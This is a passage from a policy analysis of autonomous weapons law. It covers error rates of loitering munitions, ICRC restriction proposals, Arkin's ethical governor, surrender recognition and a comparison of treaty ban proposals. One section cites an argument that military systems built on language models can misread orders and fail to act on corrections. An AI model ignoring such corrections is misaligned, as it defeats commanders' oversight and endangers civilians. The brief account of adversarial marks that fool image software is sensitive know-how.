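The expected numbers of matches assume that the software assesses each object once, with the same 1% chance of error. The other rows also assume that errors are independent, so an error about one object does not change the chance of an error about another. For the larger area, the chance of at least one wrongful match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The last row also assumes that the software always recognises the enemy radar, and that a munition encounters objects in random order and attacks the first match.

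Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because software tends to misidentify similar objects in the same way. Suppose the 200 objects consist of 20 groups of ten identical civilian radars, and the software gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The expected number of wrongful matches is still two, but the chance of having any falls to 18%, and if there are any, there are at least ten.

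A single Harpy has one warhead, so it can attack only once. A cap on the number of attacks matters when the commander launches enough munitions to strike everything that matches. In the larger area, a cap of one attack for the whole launch cuts the expected number of wrongful strikes from 2 to 0.87 if no enemy radar is present. In the smaller area it makes little difference, because there is seldom more than one wrongful match to strike. A cap is most useful when errors come in groups, because it limits what would have been ten wrongful strikes to one and gives people a chance to discover the problem before the next launch.

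Searching a smaller area also reduces the chance of finding the radar. If the radar is equally likely to be anywhere in the four square kilometres, a search of half a square kilometre will find it only one time in eight. Searching all eight parts in turn would produce the same two wrongful matches as one large search. A smaller area therefore reduces wrongful matches per radar found only if the commander has better information about where the radar is, or can choose a part with fewer civilian objects. Otherwise, the limit prevents wrongful strikes only by preventing attacks in general.

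A longer search adds risk if new objects arrive. If boats and vehicles bring 100 more civilian objects into the area every hour, each extra hour adds one expected wrongful match. The error rate may also be higher in combat than in tests, especially if the enemy uses decoys. The example also does not count civilians near a real radar, whom the munition could kill even after identifying its target correctly.

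### Attacking only objects that are military by nature

*Amended Protocol II* repeats the standard legal definition of a military objective. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge or a civilian lorry can therefore qualify through its location, purpose or use, even though it is not military by nature.

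The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates why with a civilian bus that becomes a military objective when an army uses it to carry soldiers, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus may look the same to the weapon's sensors on both occasions. A tank or a warship is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

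This restriction appeared in earlier drafts of the Geneva text, including one from December 2025, but not in the July 2026 draft. The ICRC argued that its removal, together with the lack of a ban on targeting people, significantly weakened the text, and asked states to restore it. The ICRC accepts that some of its proposed restrictions go beyond existing law, which allows attacks on objects that are military targets only because of their use.

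The military objection to letting autonomous weapons attack only tanks and other military equipment is that armies also depend on ordinary vehicles and buildings. An enemy could protect its ammunition from these weapons by carrying it in civilian lorries, which would hinder the attacker and might also endanger civilians who drive similar lorries. The restriction would matter most where jamming prevents a person from choosing each target, which is also where autonomous weapons are most useful.

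This objection is stronger for some targets than for others. A bridge stays in one place, so a person can select it before launch and the attacker would lose very little. A Ukrainian operator who marks a lorry on live video could still attack it, because the restriction would cover only autonomous weapons. But the attacker would lose the ability to send drones to find lorries by themselves. Civilian traffic makes such a search dangerous, although less so if the attacker can reliably keep civilian lorries out of the area. A treaty could make an exception for such areas, but it would need to define what counts as reliable exclusion.

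The restriction would not prevent every wrongful strike on military equipment. A burnt-out tank may offer no military advantage, and an armoured ambulance, which the law protects, may have the same hull as a troop carrier. An air defence radar is military by nature, but if it stands beside a school, a strike on it could cause excessive harm to civilians. The ICRC's more limited claim, that the restriction significantly lowers the risk of hitting a protected object, is fair.

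### Mines that must stop working

States have already accepted numerical limits on how long some weapons stay active. *Amended Protocol II* sets them for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter from a distance, which it calls remotely delivered mines. These mines need two mechanisms:

- A self-destruction mechanism blows up the mine automatically. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
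- A self-deactivating feature makes the mine inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may therefore remain after 30 days, but no more than one may still work after 120 days. If 100 mines fail to self-destruct, the second mechanism has to disable at least 99 of them. It can do so even if the timer has failed, because the battery runs down on its own. A deactivated mine still contains explosives, and someone has to remove it.

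The same standards apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and monitored areas. States could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. Other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, need an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves and a back-up deactivation feature only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rates or deadlines for them.

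A radar-hunting munition targets objects, so it resembles an anti-vehicle mine more closely than an anti-personnel mine, and the closest precedent is the weaker rule for anti-vehicle mines. States that want a strict time limit on loitering munitions would have to extend the numerical standard to weapons against objects, which they did not do for mines in 1996.

### Munitions outside the cluster bomb ban

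The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) prohibits weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Its definition leaves out a munition that has all of the following characteristics:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
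5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

This exclusion covers some sensor-fuzed munitions. A shell or bomb releases submunitions above an area where the attacker expects to find vehicles. Each one scans the ground as it falls and fires if it detects an object that matches its target profile. Because no person chooses that object, the ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons.

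States that banned cluster munitions thus exempted some autonomous ones because of their built-in limits. Each exempted munition can attack at most nine objects, since each submunition engages only one. Each submunition also searches only a small area for a short time, because it is falling. Searching for a radar would be considerably less dangerous under similar limits.

However, the convention requires only a "target object", not a military one, so the design criteria alone do not exclude a submunition that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier. The general rules of IHL still apply to its use. The convention also does not cap how many munitions an army may fire, so a hundred shells with nine submunitions each could attack 900 objects.

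The two treaties also regulate reliability differently. For anti-personnel mines, *Amended Protocol II* sets maximum failure rates and lets engineers decide how to meet them. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* requires particular mechanisms but sets no maximum failure rate for them, so a submunition with an unreliable self-destruct mechanism could still qualify for the exclusion. There is little public evidence about how well munitions that meet all five criteria perform in combat.

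### How self-destructing mines performed

The best-known field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, five years before *Amended Protocol II*. According to Small Arms Review, US forces used 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait, 27,967 of them anti-personnel and 89,667 anti-vehicle. The anti-vehicle mines, about three quarters of the total, would fall under the protocol's weaker rule today.

*Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, summarises findings by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It gives the reported failure rate of the self-destructing mines as 0.01%, which implies about 12 duds. But a contractor clearing explosives for the Kuwaiti government found 1,977 duds in one of seven battlefield sectors. If that count is correct, at least 1.7% of all the mines failed, almost 170 times the reported rate.

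POGO notes that the Department of Defense does not support these figures. In its reply to a draft of GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the department complained of factual inaccuracies and speculation. The report itself describes the effect of using self-destructing mines in the war as unknown.

Even if the count is right, it does not show that the mines would have failed the later treaty standard. That standard allows up to 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, well above 1.7%. Its stricter limit of one in 1,000 covers only mines that still work after 120 days, and some of the duds may have had dead batteries and so would not count. But 1.7% is a minimum, because it divides the duds from one sector by the mines from the whole war. POGO also cites government studies that found failure rates of 7% and of over 10% for the RAAM, an anti-vehicle mine fired by artillery.

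Testing was another problem, since a built-in time limit is hard to rely on if nobody can check that it will work. Human Rights Watch reported that scientists had trouble producing a device to test the self-destruct mechanism in each mine of the American Modular Pack Mine System. Production ended in 1993, after manufacturers had made only 50,000 of a planned 183,000 mines at $4,180 each.

Controls on the environment had weaknesses too. The auditors' report, as POGO quotes it, described concern that forces did not always record or mark areas containing self-destructing mines or duds when necessary. People clearing the ground afterwards would then not have known where those areas were, which mattered most if the self-destruct mechanisms had failed.

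Loitering munitions could have the same problems. Suppose a commander launches 100 munitions with one-hour timers, and 10% of the timers fail. If none has found a target, ten could still be searching after an hour. They will eventually run out of fuel or battery power, which ends the search much as a dead battery disables a mine. But if a warhead does not explode or disarm itself when the munition comes down, it can still injure whoever finds it. Buyers therefore need separate test results for how reliably the search ends and how reliably the warhead becomes safe.

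## Building legal and ethical limits into the software

A timer or geographic boundary limits a weapon in the same way whether it is approaching a tank or an ambulance. Some engineers want to add software that checks each attack against legal and ethical rules just before the weapon fires. This check doesn't need a radio link or an alert operator, but it works only if the weapon recognises the people and objects that the rules protect.

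### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology with funding from the US Army. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, borrowed the name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Other software on the weapon finds targets and proposes attacks. The governor then lets each proposal through or blocks it, after four steps:

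1. It gathers evidence. Sensor data and outside intelligence become short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders have authorised attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". Each identification has a degree of certainty, and commanders set the minimum before the mission.
2. It checks the prohibitions. These come from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use their weapons. One protects hospitals, another protects cultural property, and a third forbids attacks outside the mission area.
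3. It checks the obligations. These come from the mission's orders and rules of engagement, and list what the weapon must attack, such as enemy convoys.
4. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm acceptable. The more important the target is, on a scale from 1 to 5, the more harm the governor accepts. Level 1 allows none and level 5 allows a high amount.

In logical form, the weapon may fire only if

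C ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ H

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". C means that the identification is certain enough. Each F is a prohibition that the attack would violate, and each O is an obligation that applies. H means that the governor has found a way to attack with acceptable harm. A single violated prohibition blocks the attack. If no prohibition applies, the attack still needs at least one obligation, so the weapon never fires merely because nothing forbids it. A person must also have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility beforehand.

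### One blocked attack and one permitted attack

Arkin and colleagues describe two tests with a simulated drone that carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. Its targets have an importance rating of only 2, which allows little civilian harm.

In the first test, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. It has identified them with enough certainty, so C is true. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, which makes one F true, so the governor blocks the attack whatever the obligations require. The governor reports the reason so that the planning software or a commander can try something else.

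In the second test, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and the obligation to attack enemy convoys applies. The governor rejects release points from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, and finds one that spares both. H is therefore true and the drone may fire, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

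The taxi case shows a weakness in the published algorithm, which starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable release point. It therefore chooses the bomb without checking whether a missile would spare the taxi. In the researchers' invented figures, the bomb endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet and a Hellfire missile within 20 feet. One missile has a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb, but four missiles would have a 59% chance if their results were independent. The law requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, so a military lawyer would want to see that comparison.

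The governor ran only in a simulator, with invented weapon data and an invented scale of acceptable harm. The simulated drone had already identified the convoy and the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues call accurate target discrimination a major assumption of their research and left the method for weighing uncertain evidence to later work. The tests therefore show that the program can apply its rules to a correct description of the scene, but not that a drone can produce such a description in combat. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback on such projects after handing them in, and that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

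### MinAI and MaxAI

Two Australian researchers, Galliott and Scholz (2018), propose a much simpler check in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. They call software that makes the full ethical judgement MaxAI, for "maximally-just" autonomy, and regard Arkin's governor as its most advanced prototype. Their alternative, MinAI, only blocks attacks on protected people and objects. A person chooses the target and orders the attack, and the weapon cancels the attack if it unexpectedly detects something protected. Their examples of attacks to prevent are a missile striking a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it.

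| | MinAI | MaxAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to cancel an attack that a person has ordered | Whether an attack is lawful and the mission's orders require it |
| What it must recognise | Protective symbols, protected sites, signs of surrender, and people out of action | All of these, plus lawful targets, likely civilian harm, the target's military value and the orders that apply |
| Cost of missing something protected | The attack goes ahead, as it would have done without the software | The weapon may kill someone whom no person chose to attack |
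| Cost of a false alarm | A lawful attack fails, and the target may escape or fire | The same |

The third row contains the main argument for MinAI. Imperfect software can still prevent some wrongful strikes if people remain as careful as before, but they may become less careful. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, a later chapter by Galliott and Scholz (2020), lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among MinAI's potential consequences. If officers check targets less thoroughly because they expect the missile to catch their mistakes, and the missile fails to recognise a red cross, people may die who would otherwise have lived.

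False alarms could also make MinAI unpopular with armed forces. In a hypothetical example, commanders order 1,000 strikes, of which ten would hit something protected that the planners overlooked. If the software detects eight of the ten and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other strikes, it prevents eight wrongful strikes and cancels about 20 lawful ones. Protected objects are likely to be rare among carefully planned targets, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong cancellations than right ones. A commander might accept this for parked lorries, which the force can attack later.

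MinAI helps least with an anti-personnel autonomous weapon. If the weapon chooses its own target, MinAI is no longer a second check on a human decision, and failing to recognize a surrender does as much harm as it would under MaxAI.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in war. He argues that they could behave better than human soldiers, and that this would save civilian lives. He gives six reasons:

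1. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
2. Robots will eventually have better sensors for the battlefield than people have.
3. Designers can leave out emotions such as fear and anger, which cloud soldiers' judgement.
4. Robots need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to an existing belief.
5. Robots can combine information from more sources before firing, and do it faster.
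6. A robot in a team with soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations.

To show how much room there is for improvement, Arkin cites a 2006 survey of US soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, for example by kicking them or needlessly destroying their property, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment, which supports the third premise.

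However, four of the premises do not require a machine to decide whom to attack. A remote drone pilot is also out of danger and can wait before attacking. Better sensors and faster analysis can inform a human decision. A robot that monitors soldiers' conduct does not need a weapon.

The third and fourth premises are more relevant to who should decide. As an example of the fourth, Arkin suggests that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner partly because people under stress distort or neglect information that contradicts what they already believe. But machines can have a similar fault. The Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile because its criteria were too broad.

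A weapon without emotions also lacks compassion. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan watched a girl with a herd of goats circle their position and radio it to the Taliban. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a weapon programmed to kill might lawfully have done so. Under Arkin's rule, a weapon obliged to attack enemy scouts could fire unless someone had added a prohibition that covered her. A machine could therefore comply with the law more strictly than soldiers and still kill people they would spare.

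Arkin listed problems that engineers would have to solve first, including how to turn the law into rules a machine can use, how to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, and how to make responsibility clear. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. His premises support trying to build such a machine, but they are not evidence that anyone has built one.

### A soldier raises his hands

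Suppose an anti-personnel quadcopter has found an enemy soldier with a rifle. As it approaches, he drops the rifle and raises his hands. The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and commits no further hostile act. Arkin's governor has a rule for this case, which reclassifies the soldier as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

But the rule takes effect only if the recognition software reports that he has surrendered. If smoke hides his hands and the software doesn't report a surrender, no prohibition applies and the governor permits the attack. Designers could instead have the drone attack only if it has positive evidence that the soldier is still fighting. That would protect him, but it would also stop the drone from attacking many lawful targets, such as soldiers walking to their posts.

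Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender is harder for a machine to recognise than a soldier is, because the machine has to identify what a person is doing. He suggests that a weapon might identify soldiers by detecting a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who drops his rifle at his feet would still match that profile. Signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks a weapon would have to recognise the intention to surrender.

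*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects this last step. Under the law, a soldier who wants to surrender must make that clear, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and his enemy doesn't have to guess his intentions. The article argues that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some existing systems already do. Image recognition has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote, which makes his doubts about perception less convincing. Still, recognising raised hands is much easier in a clear image than at night, from a moving drone, when a wall hides half the body.

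It is also unclear how reliable the weapon would have to be. Sparrow distinguishes three possible standards:

- The weapon recognises surrender as often as soldiers actually do in combat.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort.
- It comes close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered.

People who judge weapons only by how many lives they save should accept the first standard. Those who think each surrendering soldier has a right to protection would want at least the second, because an army owes him no less protection when it sends a machine instead of a person.

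*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* ties the standard to the information an attacker can reasonably obtain. Soldiers clearing a trench can see that an enemy is badly wounded, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot. A quadcopter a few metres from its target has a view closer to the trench soldiers', so its users should have to meet a similar standard. The article accepts that poor sensors restrict where an army may use a weapon, but it would still allow very limited systems in critical missions, subject to proportionality. That condition gives a surrendering soldier little protection, because the proportionality rule weighs only harm to civilians and civilian objects. The law forbids deliberate attacks on him however valuable the mission is.

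Sparrow considers several ways around the problem of recognising surrender. If the quadcopter had to ask a person for permission, it could not attack when jamming cut the link. If it attacked only people who were firing, soldiers would stop firing whenever it came near, as they may lawfully do. Every soldier could carry a radio beacon that signals surrender, but insurgents would be unlikely to have one, and a soldier whose beacon failed could not surrender to the machine. Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easier to recognise or rarely arises. Tank crews, for example, surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. This restriction would exclude a quadcopter that hunts infantry.

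Sparrow makes an exception for a weapon that reaches its target soon after launch, because the person who launches it can check for surrender first. The exception depends on tight limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate.

Even a quadcopter that recognises a surrender cannot take prisoners. Sparrow argues that if no troops are nearby, the soldier may lawfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. The attacking side might then start to treat every surrender to a drone as a trick, which would endanger soldiers who surrender sincerely.

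### Putting a number on proportionality

Arkin's governor compares expected civilian harm with the target's importance, which somebody enters before the mission. That value can become outdated. A convoy may matter a great deal while carrying ammunition to a battle and very little once the battle is over. Musandu (2014) objects that a weapon should not determine military necessity at all and leaves that judgement to the person who deploys it.

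*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also leaves the judgement to people. It describes an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian workers inside. Destroying the headquarters would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed quadcopter would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The commander knows roughly how many mistakes to expect, so the machine does not have to weigh anything. The article concludes that the commander may use the quadcopter, and must choose it over the bomb because attackers have a duty to minimise civilian harm.

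An obvious objection is that the drone singles out civilians, whereas the bomb kills them because they are near a target. According to the article, the commander directs both weapons at the headquarters, and the drone merely executes a process. That description fits the bomb better than the drone, which leaves the building standing and selects people one by one, so it is hard to accept that the headquarters is the drone's only target. The conclusion also depends on the drone and the bomb being the only options. A drone whose operator approved each shot might kill fewer civilians than either.

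### Deception by the enemy

Enemies can fake any sign of protected status that a machine recognises. Soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone approached and pick up their rifles when it left. Sparrow points out that a weapon unable to detect this trick would be easy to neutralise, but that detecting a false surrender is much harder than recognising the gesture. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a breach of the law of war, but nobody may find out if the enemy destroys the drone before it can transmit its video.

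Galliott and Scholz consider the same trick with a painted red cross. Their weapon reacts only to protected objects that its users did not expect. If analysts have already confirmed with the Red Cross that the symbol is false, commanders can account for this before launch, and the weapon does not cancel the attack. The first false symbol may still work, but the attacker then misses a target and does not kill a civilian, which is a reasonable trade-off for MinAI.

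The opposite deception is more dangerous because it could hide a real red cross from the software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which marks that looked like ordinary wear made image software misread every stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Other researchers used software that first had to find the sign in the scene, and it recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz attribute the first result to the experimenters' cropping the images by hand, but accept that more research is needed. The experiments date from 2017 and 2018, and neither involved an enemy who had captured the weapon and could test markings against its software.

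An enemy can also falsify the data a weapon receives. Devitt would therefore require several independent sources. She describes a drone that normally identifies a target using its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own camera, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw. Requiring several sources makes deception harder, but it also lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming communications, one of the problems autonomy was supposed to solve.

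### Who answers for a wrongful strike

If the quadcopter kills the surrendering soldier, a court may struggle to decide whom to punish. *Humanity in War* warns that nobody may be accountable, or that the user may take the blame for something he or she could barely influence.

Arkin's design addresses the first by requiring a person to accept responsibility before the mission. He told Hyman that the system would also send a message to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly argues that responsibility stays with the people who chose to use the weapon, because the weapon is not an agent and only executes a process.

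Neither reply prevents the second outcome. A governor increases the number of people who influence each attack, because people had to choose the prohibitions, set the required certainty and rate the target's importance. The soldier may have died because an engineer trained the recognition software on too few images of people with raised hands. Blaming the person who launched the drone is fair only if they could have known about this weakness. Designers can help by recording who set each value and telling users which signs of surrender the weapon tends to miss.

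### Learning during a mission

The prohibitions in Arkin's governor do not change by themselves. Musandu objects that a finite list of rules will block many legitimate attacks and that the governor cannot learn from its violations. But he would not let a weapon start an attack based on what it has learned without human supervision. It could use that learning only to inspect or restrict proposed attacks. This is hard to reconcile with a rule in his own design that lets a weapon attack a target it has learned from observation to regard as hostile.

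Learning can weaken a limit even if nobody changes the rule. The rule against attacking a surrendered soldier depends on software that recognizes surrender. Suppose the quadcopter keeps learning during its mission and twice encounters fighters who raise their hands and then shoot. It may come to treat raised hands as weak evidence of surrender, and the rule would then no longer protect the next soldier who raises his hands. Tests done before the mission do not cover the altered software, and an enemy could cause such changes on purpose.

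Musandu's restriction reduces this danger, because software that can only learn to block more attacks will not start a wrongful one. An enemy could still teach it not to fire. It would be simpler to freeze the software before launch and have engineers test updates between missions. The weapon would then adapt more slowly to new camouflage, but its users would know which version they were sending.

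### Weapons that use general-purpose models

A weapon could use a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to interpret a spoken order, plan a mission or describe what its camera detects. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that military systems built on such models can misread orders and fail to act on corrections, which makes it hard to verify that they comply with international humanitarian law. The argument draws on research about AI agents in general and a hypothetical surveillance mission, so it identifies risks but does not measure how often they would occur in a weapon.

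*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more optimistic about machine learning. It accepts that AI can make a weapon less predictable, but holds that users can compensate by limiting what the weapon may attack and which munitions it carries. The less predictable the weapon, the fewer missions it may lawfully carry out. This is sensible if users can measure the weapon's predictability, which is harder with a general-purpose model. Small differences in the wording of an order can change the model's output, and nobody can test every wording.

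A governor could in principle block a language model's proposals as it would any other software's. But it would be an independent check only if separate software described the scene. If the same model both proposed the attack and reported that the target had not surrendered, one mistake could both produce the wrongful proposal and keep the governor from blocking it.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a system can be reliable only for a particular task and user. A gun that shoots down missiles has one task, which engineers can test thousands of times. An armed force that used a general-purpose model in a ship's gun, a radar-hunting munition and a quadcopter would need separate evidence for each, whatever the supplier's contract permits. It could not use the gun's results against missiles to predict how the quadcopter would treat a surrendering soldier.

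## Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

Limits on use and checks in software still let an armed force own any autonomous weapon it can build or buy. A ban rules out some weapons entirely, so nobody has to judge whether each attack with them would be lawful. Most governments that want new law would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. In *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Anand and Puscas (2023) compared ten proposals that states had submitted in Geneva and found growing support for this approach but differing views on what form the prohibitions should take.

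### What each proposal would forbid

The widest ban covers every weapon that operates without meaningful human control. Eight countries, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, drafted a CCW protocol for such a ban in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) describes a similar treaty proposed by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The treaty would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, such as those whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. It would also ban weapons that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound. A general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force would apply to everything else, in policing as well as in war.

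In November 2026, after the Geneva conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations, the ICRC repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Earlier that year, it had proposed wording for the ban on targeting people. Under the proposal, states could not develop or use an autonomous weapon that is triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The clause applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so it would also cover an anti-vehicle weapon used against people.

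A narrower ban would cover only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Under all ten proposals, states must not use such weapons, according to Anand and Puscas, but the proposals differ on whether this needs new law. Seven European states, including France and Germany, wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. An officer who launches a quadcopter under orders arguably keeps it within the chain of command, so this wording may ban few weapons that an army would want.

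China's 2022 proposal would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have five basic characteristics:

1. They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations.

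China suggested a treaty against weapons with all five traits, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. It said the list was not exhaustive, but if the ban covers only weapons with every trait, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch or freezing the software before launch. A weapon with the fourth trait is indiscriminate, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China favoured a narrow ban on the grounds that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and hinder peaceful uses of the technology.

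A moratorium would suspend the weapons while states work out permanent rules. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended that countries adopt national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics". He also wanted a panel of experts to propose an international framework within a year (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). States began talks in Geneva instead and have not agreed on a framework. A moratorium adopted in 2013 to last until they agreed would still be in force 13 years later, and only in the countries that had adopted it.

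Some states want no new prohibition. In a 2022 paper, Russia relied on existing law and warned against a definition that would limit technological progress. The United States, the United Kingdom and four allies offered non-binding principles. In November 2026 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding rules that around 100 states supported, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

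### The proposals applied to four weapons

None of these proposals assesses all four test cases, so the table's entries are inferences from the wording.

| Proposal | Ship's anti-missile gun | Radar-hunting munition | Ukrainian drone that follows a marked vehicle after losing its link | Quadcopter that hunts people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all weapons without meaningful human control | Allowed if an operator supervises it | Allowed under conditions, if the search is small and short enough for a commander to assess | Allowed, because a person chose the vehicle | Forbidden, expressly so in the campaign's version |
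| Ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people (ICRC) | Allowed under conditions, including supervision | Allowed under conditions, including a limited search and a supervisor who can intervene | Allowed, because it is not an autonomous weapon | Forbidden |
| Ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Allowed | Allowed under conditions set by existing law | Allowed | Allowed under conditions if it has any lawful use |
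| Ban weapons with China's five traits | Allowed, because the crew can stop it | Not forbidden, but not clearly acceptable if nobody can recall it | Not forbidden, but not clearly acceptable | Not forbidden, because it selects its targets |
| Moratorium on lethal autonomous robotics | Forbidden for now, unless states exempt existing defences | Forbidden for now | Allowed | Forbidden for now |
| No new prohibition | Allowed | Allowed under conditions set by existing law | Allowed | Allowed under conditions set by existing law |

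Every permanent ban would allow the ship's gun, so the need to defend ships against missiles is not a good reason to reject them all. The bans would also allow the Ukrainian drone to hit the vehicle its operator marked. If the drone switches to another vehicle by itself, the ICRC's restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature would rule out attacking a lorry.

The proposals differ most over the quadcopter. A ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully would not cover a weapon with even one lawful use, and the quadcopter could conceivably have one, for example against soldiers firing from a trench in an area that civilians left long ago. But the ICRC argues that it is hard to envisage *realistic* combat situations in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Both claims can be true, because situations that allow a lawful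 use may be rare in practice.

Some weapons fit neither category in China's proposal. A weapon is "acceptable" if it is always under human control, complies with the law, and allows people to suspend it at any time. A radar-hunting munition that nobody can recall does not qualify. But it attacks only radars and need not learn in flight, so it also lacks at least two of the traits of an unacceptable weapon. Until China says which category such a munition belongs to, the proposal does not settle how to treat loitering munitions.

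A ban must also specify which acts it covers. Russia's paper refers only to use, according to Anand and Puscas. The seven European states would also ban development, production, acquisition and deployment, and the eight-country draft protocol adds possession and transfer. If a treaty bans only use, states can still stockpile the weapons and start using them in a crisis.

### Rules for the weapons that remain

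The regulated tier would matter most for weapons like the Harpy, which few proposals would ban outright. In 2022 a group of 23 participants, including Austria, Mexico and Switzerland, wanted limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. They also wanted operators to be able to intervene in time and deactivate the weapon. The American-led group listed nearly the same limits on targets, time, area and scale, but only as measures each country might choose to adopt, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether the limits should be binding.

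The seven European states would require people to be able to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". A state could invoke this exception for weapons that nobody can recall because jamming or distance makes a radio link impossible. Chile and Mexico wanted constant supervision and the ability to interrupt an operation, which would exclude munitions that search for targets beyond radio range. They also argued that leaving the measures to each country would produce inconsistent rules.

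The eight countries' draft protocol covers more than control during an attack. States would have to register and track their autonomous weapons, avoid data sets that perpetuate social biases, and ensure that the weapons cause no lasting environmental damage. Registration could help investigators find out who made and commanded a weapon after a wrongful strike.

### Sorting weapons by what they attack

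The ICRC's ban depends on the target, and so does a classification from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, presents FLI's case and divides autonomous weapons into three classes:

- **Weapons that attack people.** FLI wants to prohibit the lethal ones.
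- **Weapons that attack crewed military vehicles and structures.** Aguirre considers these less worrying, because their targets are more likely to be lawful and large-scale damage would fall on the enemy's armed forces.
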